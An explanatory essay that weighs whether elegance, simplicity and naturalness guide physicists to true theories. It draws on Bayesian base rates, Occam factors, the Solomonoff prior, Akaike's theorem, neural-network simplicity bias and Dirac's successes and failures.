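# Elegance, simplicity and naturalness as guides to correct theory

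## What elegance, simplicity and naturalness mean, and how a track record can be judged

Physicists and mathematicians look for elegance, simplicity and naturalness in a theory, especially when they have little direct evidence for or against it. Many take these qualities as a sign that the theory is right. In *The Relation between Mathematics and Physics* (1939), the quantum theorist Paul Dirac told researchers seeking nature's laws to "strive mainly for mathematical beauty". Almost eighty years later, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in her book *Lost in Math* that such advice had led her field astray. A review of the book, *Lost in Math?* (2019), replies that physicists have to use some other criterion when the evidence cannot decide between rival theories. Both sides could be right, because beauty might be a poor criterion and still the best available. To find out, we can look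 at how often it has led physicists to true theories and how often to false ones.

### Three qualities that come apart

A theory is elegant when a great deal follows from a few, tightly connected assumptions. Branahl (2024), in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics*, adds, following Hossenfelder, that these consequences must be surprising. The standard example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists used a handful of principles to derive the slow drift of Mercury's orbit, the bending of starlight, gravitational waves and an expanding universe, which Einstein had not expected. Elegance is therefore subjective, because whether a consequence is surprising depends on who derives it.

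Simplicity is closer to counting. One can count the entities in a theory, its adjustable parameters, or the symbols it takes to write down. Unfortunately the counts disagree. When astronomers postulated Neptune to explain irregularities in the orbits of other planets, they made the solar system more complicated by one planet and kept the laws of motion as simple as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* uses this case to separate fewness of things from fewness of principles, and notes that the two usually pull in opposite directions. (Philosophers often call fewness of principles "elegance". Physicists tend to mean more by the word, namely how much follows from those principles.)

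A theory of gravity can be elegant without being simple. Newton's law fits on one short line, but Dirac pointed out that Einstein's needs an elaborate technique just to write down its equation. Dirac concluded that relativity goes against the principle of simplicity and that physicists accept it anyway because it is beautiful.

Naturalness is a narrower idea from particle physics. It requires that the values we observe not depend on precise cancellations between unrelated large numbers. If a theory yields a small quantity only because two enormous numbers agree to thirty decimal places, physicists call it unnatural. Technical definitions include more, such as the role of symmetries that keep a small number small. Making a theory more natural can make it less simple. Supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that gives every known particle a partner, would remove a suspicious cancellation in the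 mass of the Higgs boson, the particle tied to the origin of other particles' masses. It rests on a single symmetry, and many physicists find it elegant, but it also doubles the list of particles and, as Branahl notes, brings up to 105 free parameters.

An elegant theory can also be unnatural. General relativity allows a constant that represents the energy of empty space. In *What Naturalness Measures*, Profumo (2026) gives the usual comparison, in which a standard estimate of this energy exceeds the observed value by about 120 powers of ten, so something would have to cancel the excess almost perfectly. Profumo thinks naturalness reasoning is weakest here, because no one has a controlled theory of how the energy of empty space gravitates at the smallest scales.

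Physicists often conflate these ideas. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) cites several who call naturalness an aesthetic principle. Profumo objects that this makes naturalness too easy to dismiss, since some versions of it make definite claims about symmetry or about how physics at different scales fits together, and these must be judged on grounds other than taste. An argument against beauty therefore does not automatically count against naturalness, and a success for simplicity is not necessarily a success for elegance.

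### Working on a theory and believing it

A physicist who says "this idea is too pretty to ignore" may mean that it deserves a few years of work, or that it is probably true. The philosopher Larry Laudan called the first attitude pursuit and the second acceptance. Pursuing a theory means refining it, applying it to new problems and finding ways to test it, while accepting it means treating it as true.

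Scientists often pursue ideas they don't accept as true. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, mention the Ising model of magnetism, which physicists study even though they know it grossly distorts real magnets. On their account, deciding to pursue an idea is like making an investment, in which the researcher weighs the possible results and their likelihood against the time and money required. Belief in the idea may hardly matter. Before 2012, for example, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Duerr and Fischer hold that simplicity, or the power to unify separate facts, can be a good reason to investigate a theory without being enough to accept it. Morgan (2013), in *The Value of Beauty in Theory Pursuit*, goes further, arguing that beauty may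 properly guide research in some cases even if it is no sign of truth, because researchers are entitled to some freedom in what they value.

The philosopher James McAllister shows in *Dirac and the Aesthetic Evaluation of Theories* that Dirac used beauty both to choose his own research and as a reason to believe the finished theory. Valuing beauty only because it makes work pleasant needs no historical defence. But Dirac's second use needs a track record, because beauty should raise our confidence in a theory only if true theories are beautiful more often than false ones.

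### Bayes' rule and the four-way count

Bayes' rule is the piece of probability theory that turns "more often" into a number. Start with the odds that a theory is true before anyone considers its looks. Then multiply by how much more common beauty is among true theories than among false ones:

odds after = odds before × (share of true theories that are beautiful ÷ share of false theories that are beautiful)

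Suppose that experts find 90% of true theories beautiful, and 30% of false candidates. (The figures are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones.) Then beauty multiplies the odds of truth by 3, which sounds like a strong recommendation. But suppose also that only one candidate in 100 is true. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 3 to 99, or 1 to 33. So a beautiful candidate is true about 3% of the time. It is easier to see why with a thousand candidates:

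| | Beautiful | Ugly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| False | 297 | 693 | 990 |
| Total | 306 | 694 | 1,000 |

Nearly all true theories are beautiful, but nearly all beautiful theories are false, because there are so many false candidates that even if only a modest share are beautiful, they far outnumber the true ones. If half of the candidates were true, the same sense of beauty would be right 75% of the time. Beauty alone could raise a candidate with a 1% chance of being true to even odds only if it multiplied the odds by 99, which would require fewer than 1% of false theories to be beautiful.

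Ignoring the starting odds is a common mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, illustrate it with a medical test that catches every infected person and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 of every 1,000 people tested will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Their target is the argument that successful scientific theories must be true because their success would otherwise be a miracle, but the same arithmetic applies to beautiful theories.

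They also point out that such a test can be useful. A hospital could give a better, more expensive test to 51 people instead of 1,000. In the table, a physicist who works only on beautiful candidates has 306 to examine instead of 1,000, and misses only one of the ten true ones. This saves work if an experiment follows. A sense of beauty can therefore help physicists choose which theories to pursue, even if it is nearly worthless for deciding which to accept.

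A track record has to count four kinds of theory: beautiful and true, beautiful and false, ugly and true, and ugly and false. Stories about Einstein cover only the first. *Illusions of causality*, a psychological study of how people misjudge cause and effect, illustrates the problem. Of 100 patients who take a pill, 80 recover, and so do 80 of 100 who don't take it. The pill does nothing, but anyone who looks only at the patients who took it and recovered will find 80 cases that seem to show it works. In experiments, people often see an effect where there is none.

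Critics of beauty can make the same mistake in reverse. Scientific American's *Beauty Does Not Equal Truth, in Physics or Elsewhere* quotes Hossenfelder as writing that experiments have ruled out beautiful theories "in the hundreds". That is strong evidence against believing a theory because it is beautiful, but it is not evidence that beauty is uninformative. To show that, one would need to know how the ugly candidates fared. In the table above, beauty triples the odds even though 297 beautiful theories failed.

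Probably no one can fill the boxes properly. Magnus and Callender quote the philosopher Peter Lewis, who wrote in 2001 that the parallel question about successful theories could be settled only by a thorough survey of past theories, true and false, successful and not, and that nothing like it had been attempted. They doubt that there is even a neutral way to count theories, and ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. Supersymmetry, with its 105 free parameters, could likewise be counted as one beautiful but unconfirmed theory or as thousands. The absolute odds will therefore probably stay unknown, but the ratio between true and false theories is a more modest target, and rough evidence about it is worth having.

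### How the record gets distorted

Even rough evidence can mislead, because the cases that come to mind are not a fair sample. Statisticians call this a selection effect. The most obvious one arises because people forget failures and textbooks teach the theories that worked. Suppose textbooks include all 9 of the true beautiful theories in the table but only 3 of the 297 false beautiful ones, as cautionary tales. A student would conclude that 75% of beautiful theories are true, when the real figure is 3%.

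An anonymous reader of Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay about the mathematical study of agents, complained that people hear about the elegant structures in pure mathematics that later turned out to be useful, but never about the great majority that did not. Another reader answered that most experiments are discarded too, and that counting failures ignores how much the successes were worth. This is a fair argument for pursuing elegant ideas, since one success like relativity can make up for many dead ends, but it doesn't make the next elegant idea more likely to be true.

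People also change their minds about what is beautiful once they know what is true. Branahl observes that physicists often call a theory elegant only after it has succeeded. Hossenfelder describes physicists deciding that the wrong ideas were never so beautiful anyway. A comment in Dirac's lecture may be an example. The physicist Pascual Jordan had tried to base a better quantum theory on an unusual kind of algebra. Dirac said that the attempt had failed, "as one would rather expect", given that this algebra is not a specially beautiful branch of mathematics. He said this after the failure, so we can't tell from the comment whether he had thought so beforehand.

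Epicycles, the circles upon circles with which ancient astronomers described the motion of the planets, are a better-known case. Today they are a byword for ugliness, and the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) used them that way in *When does the quest for beauty lead science astray?* Hossenfelder replied that he had it backwards, because astronomers held on to epicycles out of a belief that circles were beautiful. It is therefore unclear whether to classify epicycles as beautiful or ugly. McAllister (1989), in *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason*, offers a reason to expect this kind of difficulty. He suggests that scientists learn their aesthetic criteria from earlier theories, so their taste lags behind the science.

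Hindsight can give beauty a good track record even if it is no guide to truth. Suppose experts at first find 30% of true theories and 30% of false ones beautiful, then come to admire another 60% of the true theories simply because they worked. Historians will find that experts admired 90% of true theories and 30% of false ones, the same factor of 3 as before. The only protection is to use judgements written down before the result was known.

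Finally, most of the famous examples come from fundamental physics, which may not be typical of science. Physicists in this field are looking for a few basic laws that underlie everything else, which is why, according to Branahl, they rely on aesthetic criteria more than other scientists do. Dirac limited the principle of simplicity to fundamental laws, and he used the example of a gas at fixed temperature to show why. Rough measurements suggest that the gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume, but he warned that it would be wrong to expect better measurements to fit this simple rule more closely.

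Outside physics the experience has been mixed. Gelman and a colleague spent a long time looking for the right formula for a statistical model's effective number of parameters. They then realised there was no such formula, and instead checked directly how well a model predicts data left out when fitting it. The philosopher Elliott Sober, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks we should expect this sort of unevenness, because whatever makes parsimony reasonable in one field may have nothing to do with why it matters in another. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (2009), Huemer examined four accounts of why scientists should prefer theories with fewer entities and found that none extended naturally to the two philosophical debates he considered.

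### A field with few outside checks

Agent theory is the mathematical study of idealised systems that form beliefs and choose actions, and its branch aimed at AI safety is called agent foundations. Researchers in this branch want to know what very capable agents would be like before anyone builds them, so they work mostly with definitions and proofs. Altair, who does such work, wrote in August 2025 that he found it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant, because the powerful agents he wanted to understand did not exist yet and, in his view, existing AI models did not show the phenomenon. He compares the field to the theory of computation, much of which mathematicians worked out before there were computers to try it on. The anonymous critic of his essay replied that humans and current AI models are both agents of a sort, and that a theory that doesn't cover either is unlikely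 to be reliable about anything stronger. A proof can show that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that those definitions are the right ones for real agents. To choose definitions, researchers have to rely largely on their own judgement, including their sense of what is simple and elegant, and a bad choice could go uncorrected for a long time.

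## Whether simpler theories are likelier to be true or to predict well

Statisticians and philosophers have tried for about a century to justify preferring simpler theories. Four of their arguments hold up fairly well, but they use different meanings of "simple" and support different conclusions. None shows that the simpler of two theories is usually the true one without an added assumption about the world.

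### The Occam factor

Suppose we measure the position of a falling ball at ten moments. The schoolbook formula has two adjustable numbers, the ball's initial speed and its acceleration, and it misses most of the points slightly because of measurement errors. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers goes through all of them exactly, but hardly anyone would trust it to predict an eleventh point. The statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted to know why. In 1921 he and Dorothy Wrinch gave simpler laws a higher starting probability, which assumes that simpler laws are more likely to be true when that is what we want to find out.

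In 1979 the physicist Edwin Jaynes found that this assumption is often unnecessary, because ordinary probability theory already penalises the more flexible law. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, reviews the reasoning. A law with an adjustable parameter θ makes a different prediction for each value of θ. To find out how well the law as a whole predicted the data, we average over those values, giving each the weight it deserved before the data came in:

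Z = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ

Here L(θ) is the probability of the data if the parameter equals θ, and π(θ), called the prior, is the weight given to that value. Dividing one law's Z by another's gives the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under the first law than under the second. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds by this number to get the odds given the data.

In the easiest case, the prior spreads evenly over a range of width W, and the law fits the data well, with probability about L_max, only inside a smaller range of width w. Then

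Z ≈ L_max × (w / W)

L_max measures how well the law fits at its best. The fraction w/W is the Occam factor, named after Occam's razor, the maxim that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. If a parameter could have been anywhere from −50 to 50, and the data leave a range only one unit wide, the factor is 1/100. The law's best fit must then be more than 100 times better than that of a rival without the parameter for the law to come out ahead.

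Fowlie works through the falling ball with two candidate laws:

quadratic: s = ut + ½at²

cubic: s = ut + ½at² + ct³

Here s is the ball's position, t the time, u the initial speed and a the acceleration. The extra parameter c allows the acceleration to change during the fall. Fowlie's prior for c is a bell curve centred on zero with a width of 50 m/s³, so c could easily be large. The measurements then come in one at a time. The first favours the quadratic law by a factor of 1.2 and the second by 2.9. These two points give a fair estimate of u and a, so the quadratic law now makes a sharp prediction for the third point, while the cubic law still allows a broad range of positions. The third measurement matches the quadratic law's prediction and favours that law by a factor of about 18. Three points are enough to estimate the cubic law's three parameters, so it predicts the fourth measurement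 almost as well as the quadratic law, which gains only another factor of about 2. The four factors multiply to about 120, so someone who started with even odds between the two laws would now be more than 99% sure of the quadratic one.

This result depends heavily on the prior's width of 50. Suppose that c stands for a possible change in the strength of gravity over time. Physicists already know that any such change must be tiny, so the prior for c should be far narrower than 1 m/s³. The two laws then make nearly the same predictions, and the Bayes factor is about 1, so the cubic law isn't penalized for its extra parameter. If the falling object is a sheet of paper, which flutters, c could well be large, and a wide prior makes sense again. We have to choose the prior from what we know about gravity or paper, because the data can't determine it.

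The Occam factor penalises a theory for allowing many outcomes that didn't happen, not for having parameters as such. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, distinguish theories with few components from theories with little flexibility. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is simple only in the second sense. The Occam factor concerns only flexibility, so if two theories have no adjustable parameters and fit the data equally well, it gives no reason to prefer the one with fewer entities.

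It also doesn't determine the starting odds. Fowlie, who uses the same method to defend naturalness arguments about the Higgs mass, points out that anyone with strong reasons to believe gravity changes over time should start with odds in favour of the cubic law. Those odds could cancel a factor of 120.

### The Solomonoff prior

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to set the starting odds for every hypothesis that a computer can express. Write each hypothesis as a program for some fixed general-purpose computer, and give a program that is ℓ bits long the weight 2^(−ℓ). This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. The starting probability of a string of data x is then the total weight of the programs that would print it:

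M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out any program that only adds unneeded bits to the end of another, so the total is at most 1. Simplicity here means having a short description. A hypothesis that takes ten fewer bits to write down than another starts with 1,024 times the other's weight.

Suppose we predict this way, always betting on the outcome that M makes more probable, and the data are a series of yes/no outcomes that some program L bits long would print. We will then make at most L mistakes, however long the series goes on. Whenever we are wrong, the actual outcome had a probability of at most one half under M, so each mistake at least halves the probability under M of the series so far. That probability can never fall below 2^(−L), because the correct program alone contributes that much.

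The difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Write K_A(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints x in language A, and K_B(x) for the same in language B. Then

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where c is roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. The constant c does not depend on x. Defenders of the method therefore often treat the choice of language as unimportant, and with unlimited data they are right, since changing the language adds at most c to the number of possible mistakes.

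With little data, the choice of language can matter more than anything else. A 1,000-bit translator between two languages would be very short, about 125 characters of text, but could change a hypothesis's starting weight by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. When one hypothesis correctly predicts a yes/no observation with certainty and another treats it as a coin toss, the observation doubles the odds in favour of the first. It would take 1,000 such observations to overcome a 1,000-bit handicap, so a researcher with only fifty might get an answer that mostly reflected the language. One could even design a language in which a favourite theory takes a single bit. Anything built on such a prior has the same weakness, including AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent.

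Probability theory forces everyone to have a weak preference for short programs. There are infinitely many programs and their weights can't add up to more than 1, so the weights must eventually shrink as programs get longer. But the shrinking can start late enough that someone could give most of the weight to programs about a million bits long.

Learners may need some ranking of theories more than they need a ranking by simplicity. Gilboa and Samuelson (2009), in *Preferring Simplicity*, imagine two commuters who check in successive 12-hour periods whether a bus is running and observe no, yes, no, yes, no, yes. Sally adopts the simplest rule and expects the alternation to continue. Lisa accepts any rule that fits, and happens to pick the binary digits of 43/128, which match all six observations and then predict one more bus followed by none. With no ranking of theories, Lisa will always find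 a new rule to fit whatever has happened, and she may never do better than chance. Sally rejects the wrong rules in order until she reaches the right one. But this argument works for any list on which each theory has only finitely many others ahead of it, and Gilboa and Samuelson say that the ranking could come from plausibility, aesthetics or social norms. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, in *Ockham, Complexity, and Truth*, similarly complains that supporters of this approach have defined simplicity but have not explained why a bias towards it finds the truth better than some other bias.

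### Akaike's theorem

A model that is too flexible fits the random errors in the data along with the real pattern, and then predicts new data badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how large the effect is. Take a model with k adjustable parameters and choose the values that make the data most probable. The logarithm of that probability, ln L_max, is too optimistic about new data from the same source, and in large samples the excess is on average about k. So a fair estimate of how well the model will predict is

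ln L_max − k

An extra parameter is therefore worth including only if it makes the existing data at least 2.7 times more probable. Forster and Sober (1994) brought this result into philosophy in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*. Many philosophers had thought that data alone can't determine what shape of curve to draw, so we have to choose by a taste for simplicity. Forster and Sober replied that the data can guide the choice if the aim is accurate prediction.

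A small calculation shows why a false model can give more accurate estimates than a true one. Two orchards grow apples whose weights vary with a standard deviation of 10 grams, and the average apple is 1 gram heavier in one orchard than in the other. We weigh the same number of apples from each. Under the true model the orchards differ, so we calculate an average for each, while under the false model they are the same, so we pool all the apples and calculate one average. The table gives the expected squared error in the estimated average for an orchard, in square grams.

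| Apples weighed per orchard | Two averages (true model) | One average (false model) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With fewer than 200 apples from each orchard, the false model is more accurate. Pooling the orchards doubles the sample, which reduces the random error by more than the false assumption adds. Akaike's formula gives the same answer, since on average the two-parameter model scores better only with more than 200 apples per orchard. We already knew that the simple model was false, because two orchards would almost never have exactly the same average. *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* (Sober, 2002) observes that scientists often keep using models they know to be false, and in this case they would be right to do so.

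Fatollahi (2023), in *Akaike and the No Miracle Argument for Scientific Realism*, tries to reconnect predictive accuracy with truth. He measures a theory's closeness to the truth by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far its probabilities differ from the real ones. On this measure, a model that predicts well is close to the truth almost by definition. That seems reasonable for predicting what apples will weigh, but the pooled model is still wrong about whether the orchards differ. Questions in fundamental physics are usually of the second kind, such as whether a particle or a symmetry exists.

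Akaike's theorem also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old. It does not show whether a simple model will predict well in unfamiliar conditions, and it gives no reason to prefer simplicity when the data contain no random error.

### Changing one's mind as rarely as possible

In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) calls the textbook defences of Occam's razor "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". Some philosophers, for example, defend simple theories on the grounds that they explain more or are easier to test. Kelly answers that if the truth is complicated, it won't have those properties. In a 2004 talk, *Ockham's Razor and the Highway to the Truth*, he said that a fixed preference for simplicity can no more indicate the truth than a broken thermometer can indicate the temperature.

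His own defence concerns the route scientists take to the truth. Suppose that physicists want to know how many kinds of particle exist. Every kind will eventually appear, but it may take any length of time, and so far they have seen two. Anna always says that there are as many kinds as she has seen. Ben expects a third and says three. If the third kind keeps failing to appear, Ben must at some point switch to two, or he will be wrong forever if there are only two. But the third kind may then appear, and he has to return to three. He has then changed his mind twice, and Anna only once. Anyone who counts kinds that haven't been seen risks a reversal that Anna avoids, and no method that is sure to reach the truth can do better than hers in the worst case.

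The argument's main attraction is that it does not assume the world is probably simple. But it gives Anna no reason to think that two is the right answer today. If there are fifty kinds of particle, she will be wrong 48 times before she is right, and if the third kind turns up tomorrow, Ben will have done better than she did. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that Kelly therefore gives us no grounds for confidence that a simple theory describes the world correctly. This is a large gap if, as Kelly believes, scientists rely on simplicity even in their best-tested theories.

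Others doubt the set-up. A reader of *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complained that the rules of the game, in which Nature tries to mislead the scientist as much as possible, seem designed to make Occam's razor win. In *Occam's Razor*, a page from his online notebook, the statistician Cosma Shalizi finds some of the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, though he expects that Kelly and his collaborators can fix them. The basic point about Anna and Ben seems right to methodologists on either side, but only as advice about how to search, which would still be good advice in a very complicated world.

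### Simple and complex forecasts

Forecasting offers a direct test, because forecasters commit themselves before the outcome is known. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviews 32 papers containing 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods on the same task, in areas including sales, economic indicators and elections. The simple method was about as accurate as the complex one, or more accurate, in 81 of the comparisons (84%). In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were on average 27% larger.

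However, Green and Armstrong define "simple" unusually. They call a method simple if the people who use the forecasts can understand it, regardless of how many variables it has. One of their best examples is a model of US presidential elections that includes all 27 variables from nine established models. Its errors were 48% lower than those of the typical established model. It gives all the variables equal weight instead of fitting a separate weight for each, so by Akaike's count of adjustable parameters it is simpler than many models with far fewer variables. His theorem would lead us to expect it to predict well.

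Green and Armstrong themselves judged which methods were simple, and they describe their estimates as crude. Their 84% figure includes ties. They were also introducing a special journal issue on simplicity in forecasting, although they spent more than two years asking colleagues for opposing evidence. The size of the advantage seems to depend a lot on which complex methods the simple ones are compared with. In a 1982 forecasting competition with 1,001 data series, the two simplest suitable methods had errors 34% smaller than those of 16 more complex ones. In a later competition, published in 2000, the simpler methods' advantage was only about 1%. Green and Armstrong think that by then contestants had learned what worked, and entered fewer of the complex methods that had failed badly. That is plausible, but it also suggests that much of the earlier gap came from bad complex methods. *Is there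 a golden rule?* (2015), a commentary in the same journal issue, warns that no single forecasting method works for every problem.

The review shows that added complexity often doesn't improve predictions when data are noisy and limited. It provides little evidence about whether the simple methods describe the world correctly. For example, a common one predicts that next month will be the same as this month, but it isn't regarded as a theory of the economy.

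### Why enormous neural networks don't overfit

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the program gives the right answers on a set of examples. Large networks often predict well, even when they have far more parameters than examples and so, by the reasoning above, should overfit badly.

Part of the explanation is that counting parameters is a poor way to measure how complicated a network's behaviour is. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied networks that receive seven yes/no inputs and give one yes/no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a network's behaviour is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible lists. They set the parameters at random, without any training,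 and looked at which lists came out. The lists that came up most often were all simple ones, such as long runs of the same answer. (They measured simplicity by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list.)

This happens because many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. A network will output "no" for every input as long as its final sum stays below a threshold, and a huge range of settings will keep it there. An irregular list of outputs requires many parameters to take values that work together, so few settings produce one. Although a large network can produce almost any list, a random setting is therefore far more likely to produce a simple one. Similarly, typing at random is more likely to produce a short computer program than a long one.

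*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this bias is what makes networks predict well. Earlier researchers had trouble testing this because they could not change the bias much without changing the rest of the network. Mingard and colleagues used a type of network in which the bias weakens as the starting parameters are drawn from a wider range. Their networks had ten layers and well over 10,000 parameters. For each target, they trained a network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got every answer right, then tested it on the other 64, and repeated this 1,000 times.

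About 2 × 10^19 lists agree with the 64 training answers. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test. When the target was simple, the networks with the strong bias did much better, and those with the weaker bias did significantly worse. Both kinds of network did badly when the target was very complicated.

Even the weaker bias was enormous by ordinary standards. It made the simplest lists about 10^25 times likelier than the average list. This wasn't enough, because there are so many complicated lists. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of lists, so a learner needs to make each list about half as likely for every extra bit just to keep the complicated ones from swamping the rest. The strongly biased networks did almost exactly that, with

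P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

where P(f) is the chance that a random setting produces the behaviour f and K(f) is its complexity. This has the same form as the Solomonoff prior, although no one had programmed it in. Mingard and colleagues then combined this chance with how well each behaviour fitted the examples, and could predict quite closely how complicated the trained networks' answers would be. They found similar patterns in networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, though those systems were too large for the full calculation.

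Something similar can happen in ordinary curve fitting. Dubova and colleagues show polynomials fitted to noisy points from a cubic curve. A straight line predicts badly, a cubic predicts well, and a polynomial of degree 20 overfits, but a polynomial of degree 1,000 predicts well again. Many polynomials of that degree pass through the points, so the prediction depends on which one the fitting procedure picks, and common procedures tend to pick a smooth one.

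These results are good evidence that a preference for simple behaviour helps with many real tasks, but they are also evidence about the tasks themselves. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that the biased networks and the random guesser do equally badly when averaged over all possible targets. The networks do better on real tasks because the targets people care about are much simpler than most possible ones. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks in science reflects something deep about nature. That may be true, but researchers train networks on problems where they expect to find a pattern, and those problems are not a fair sample of nature. Simplicity here also means only that the network's list of answers compresses well. A physicist who saw the network's 10,000 parameters would probably not call it a simple or elegant theory.

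### Crick's warning

Francis Crick, who trained as a physicist before he helped discover the structure of DNA, thought that simplicity was a good guide in physics but a bad one in biology. He wrote that Occam's razor "can be a very dangerous implement in biology" (quoted by Fowlie), and he found physicists too ready to invent biological models that were too neat and too powerful. A good reason to expect this difference is that evolution modifies whatever organisms already have. Their parts therefore often carry traces of a long history, and the mechanism that evolved may be one that an engineer would find needlessly complicated.

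Crick's exception for physics may be too generous. Kelly and Genin (2014), in *Complexity, Ockham’s Razor, and Truth*, mention parity conservation, the principle that the laws of nature look the same in a mirror. Physicists trusted this simpler assumption so much that Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang won the 1957 Nobel Prize for the work that led to its overthrow.

In other fields too, whether to assume something simple depends on what one already knows. Dubova and colleagues compare an untested drug with aspirin. We can reasonably start by assuming that the untested drug does nothing, since most drugs don't do what their inventors hope. But assuming that aspirin has no side effects would be foolish, because we know that it acts on the body in several ways. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* goes further and recommends being actively suspicious of simple solutions to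 problems that people have failed to solve for decades. A simple image-recognition program that seems to work often relies on some superficial feature of its training pictures, and fails when the pictures change.

A theory that is too simple can also mislead researchers about what to test next. Dubova and others simulated communities of scientists who started with somewhat wrong theories and gradually improved them through experiments. Some communities chose experiments to confirm a theory, to refute it, or to decide between rivals, and others chose at random. In every simulated setting, the communities that chose at random ended up with more predictive theories.

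## Physical theories admired for their beauty, and which of them held up

Physicists usually defend the search for beauty with stories about particular people, above all Dirac and Einstein, but both men were also wrong about some beautiful theories. Taste can't easily explain why the same person was right about one theory and wrong about another, so we have to look for the explanation in the theories themselves or in luck.

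### Dirac's equation and his large numbers

In 1928 Dirac wanted an equation for the electron that satisfied both quantum mechanics and Einstein's special theory of relativity. Relativity connects a particle's energy E with its momentum p and mass m by

E² = p²c² + m²c⁴

where c is the speed of light. The basic equation of quantum mechanics, which Erwin Schrödinger had published in 1926, uses the energy itself and not its square, and Dirac wanted to keep that form. For motion along a line, he needed something like

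E = αpc + βmc²

Squaring this gives back the relativistic formula only if α² = 1, β² = 1 and αβ + βα = 0. No ordinary numbers meet all three conditions, but matrices (square tables of numbers) can, because the result of multiplying two matrices may depend on their order. In three dimensions the smallest matrices that work have four rows, so the electron's wave must have four components. Physicists had previously added the electron's spin to quantum mechanics by hand. The equation is elegant because the spin follows from its few assumptions, along with the correct strength of the electron's magnetism.

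The equation also allowed electrons with negative energy, which nobody had seen. In 1928 Dirac thought he could discard these solutions, according to *Observability, Unobservability and the Copenhagen Interpretation in Dirac's Methodology of Physics* (2019). A year later he suggested that negative-energy electrons fill all of space without our noticing, and that a gap or "hole" among them looks like a positively charged particle. He decided that the holes were protons. The historian Helge Kragh explains in *Dirac, Paul* that the idea was attractive because physicists then thought matter consisted only of electrons and protons, so Dirac would have reduced everything to one kind of particle. Dirac called this "the dream of philosophers" and held on to the idea for more than a year, although Niels Bohr and most other physicists rejected it.

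A proton is about 1,800 times heavier than an electron, and Dirac could not explain why a hole should be so much heavier too. *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* describes the two objections that led him to abandon the idea that holes were protons. Robert Oppenheimer showed that electrons would fall into the holes so fast that hydrogen atoms would last almost no time, and the mathematician Hermann Weyl proved that the theory treats positive and negative charge alike, so a hole must have the same mass as an electron. In 1931 Dirac instead predicted a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson found this particle, the positron, in cosmic rays in 1932.

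Dirac's taste both helped and misled him within three years. The elegance of the equation led him to take its strange solutions seriously, and he was right to. But simplicity, in the sense of having few kinds of particles, led him to misidentify them, and other theorists corrected him by calculation before any experiment could. The positron was a real prediction, but according to *Searching for an equation* (2011), the vast majority of physicists had accepted the equation before Anderson's discovery. They were much less keen on the holes. Dirac's 1931 paper also predicted particles with a single magnetic pole, which have never been found. Late in life he was inclined to think that they don't exist.

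His large numbers hypothesis of 1937 had far less behind it. The electrical attraction between an electron and a proton is roughly 10³⁹ times as strong as their gravitational attraction. The age of the universe, in units of about the time light takes to cross an electron, is also roughly 10³⁹. Dirac refused to believe that this was a coincidence. But the universe gets older, so if the two numbers are to stay equal, the ratio of the forces must grow too. Keep the charges and masses of the particles fixed, and gravity has to weaken in proportion to the age of the universe t:

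G ∝ 1/t

where G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. For a universe 13.8 billion years old, G should now be falling by about 7 parts in 100 billion each year.

Few scientists took much interest in Dirac's idea that gravity was stronger in the past, according to *Gravitation and the earth sciences* (2015). In 1948 the physicist Edward Teller pointed out that stronger gravity would have made the Sun brighter and the Earth's orbit smaller. He calculated that the oceans would have been close to boiling 200 or 300 million years ago, when plenty of animals lived in them. *Varying Alpha* (2009) describes letters from 1967 in which Dirac still defended the idea, suggesting that the Sun regularly picks up material as it orbits the galaxy, in just the amounts needed to cancel the overheating.

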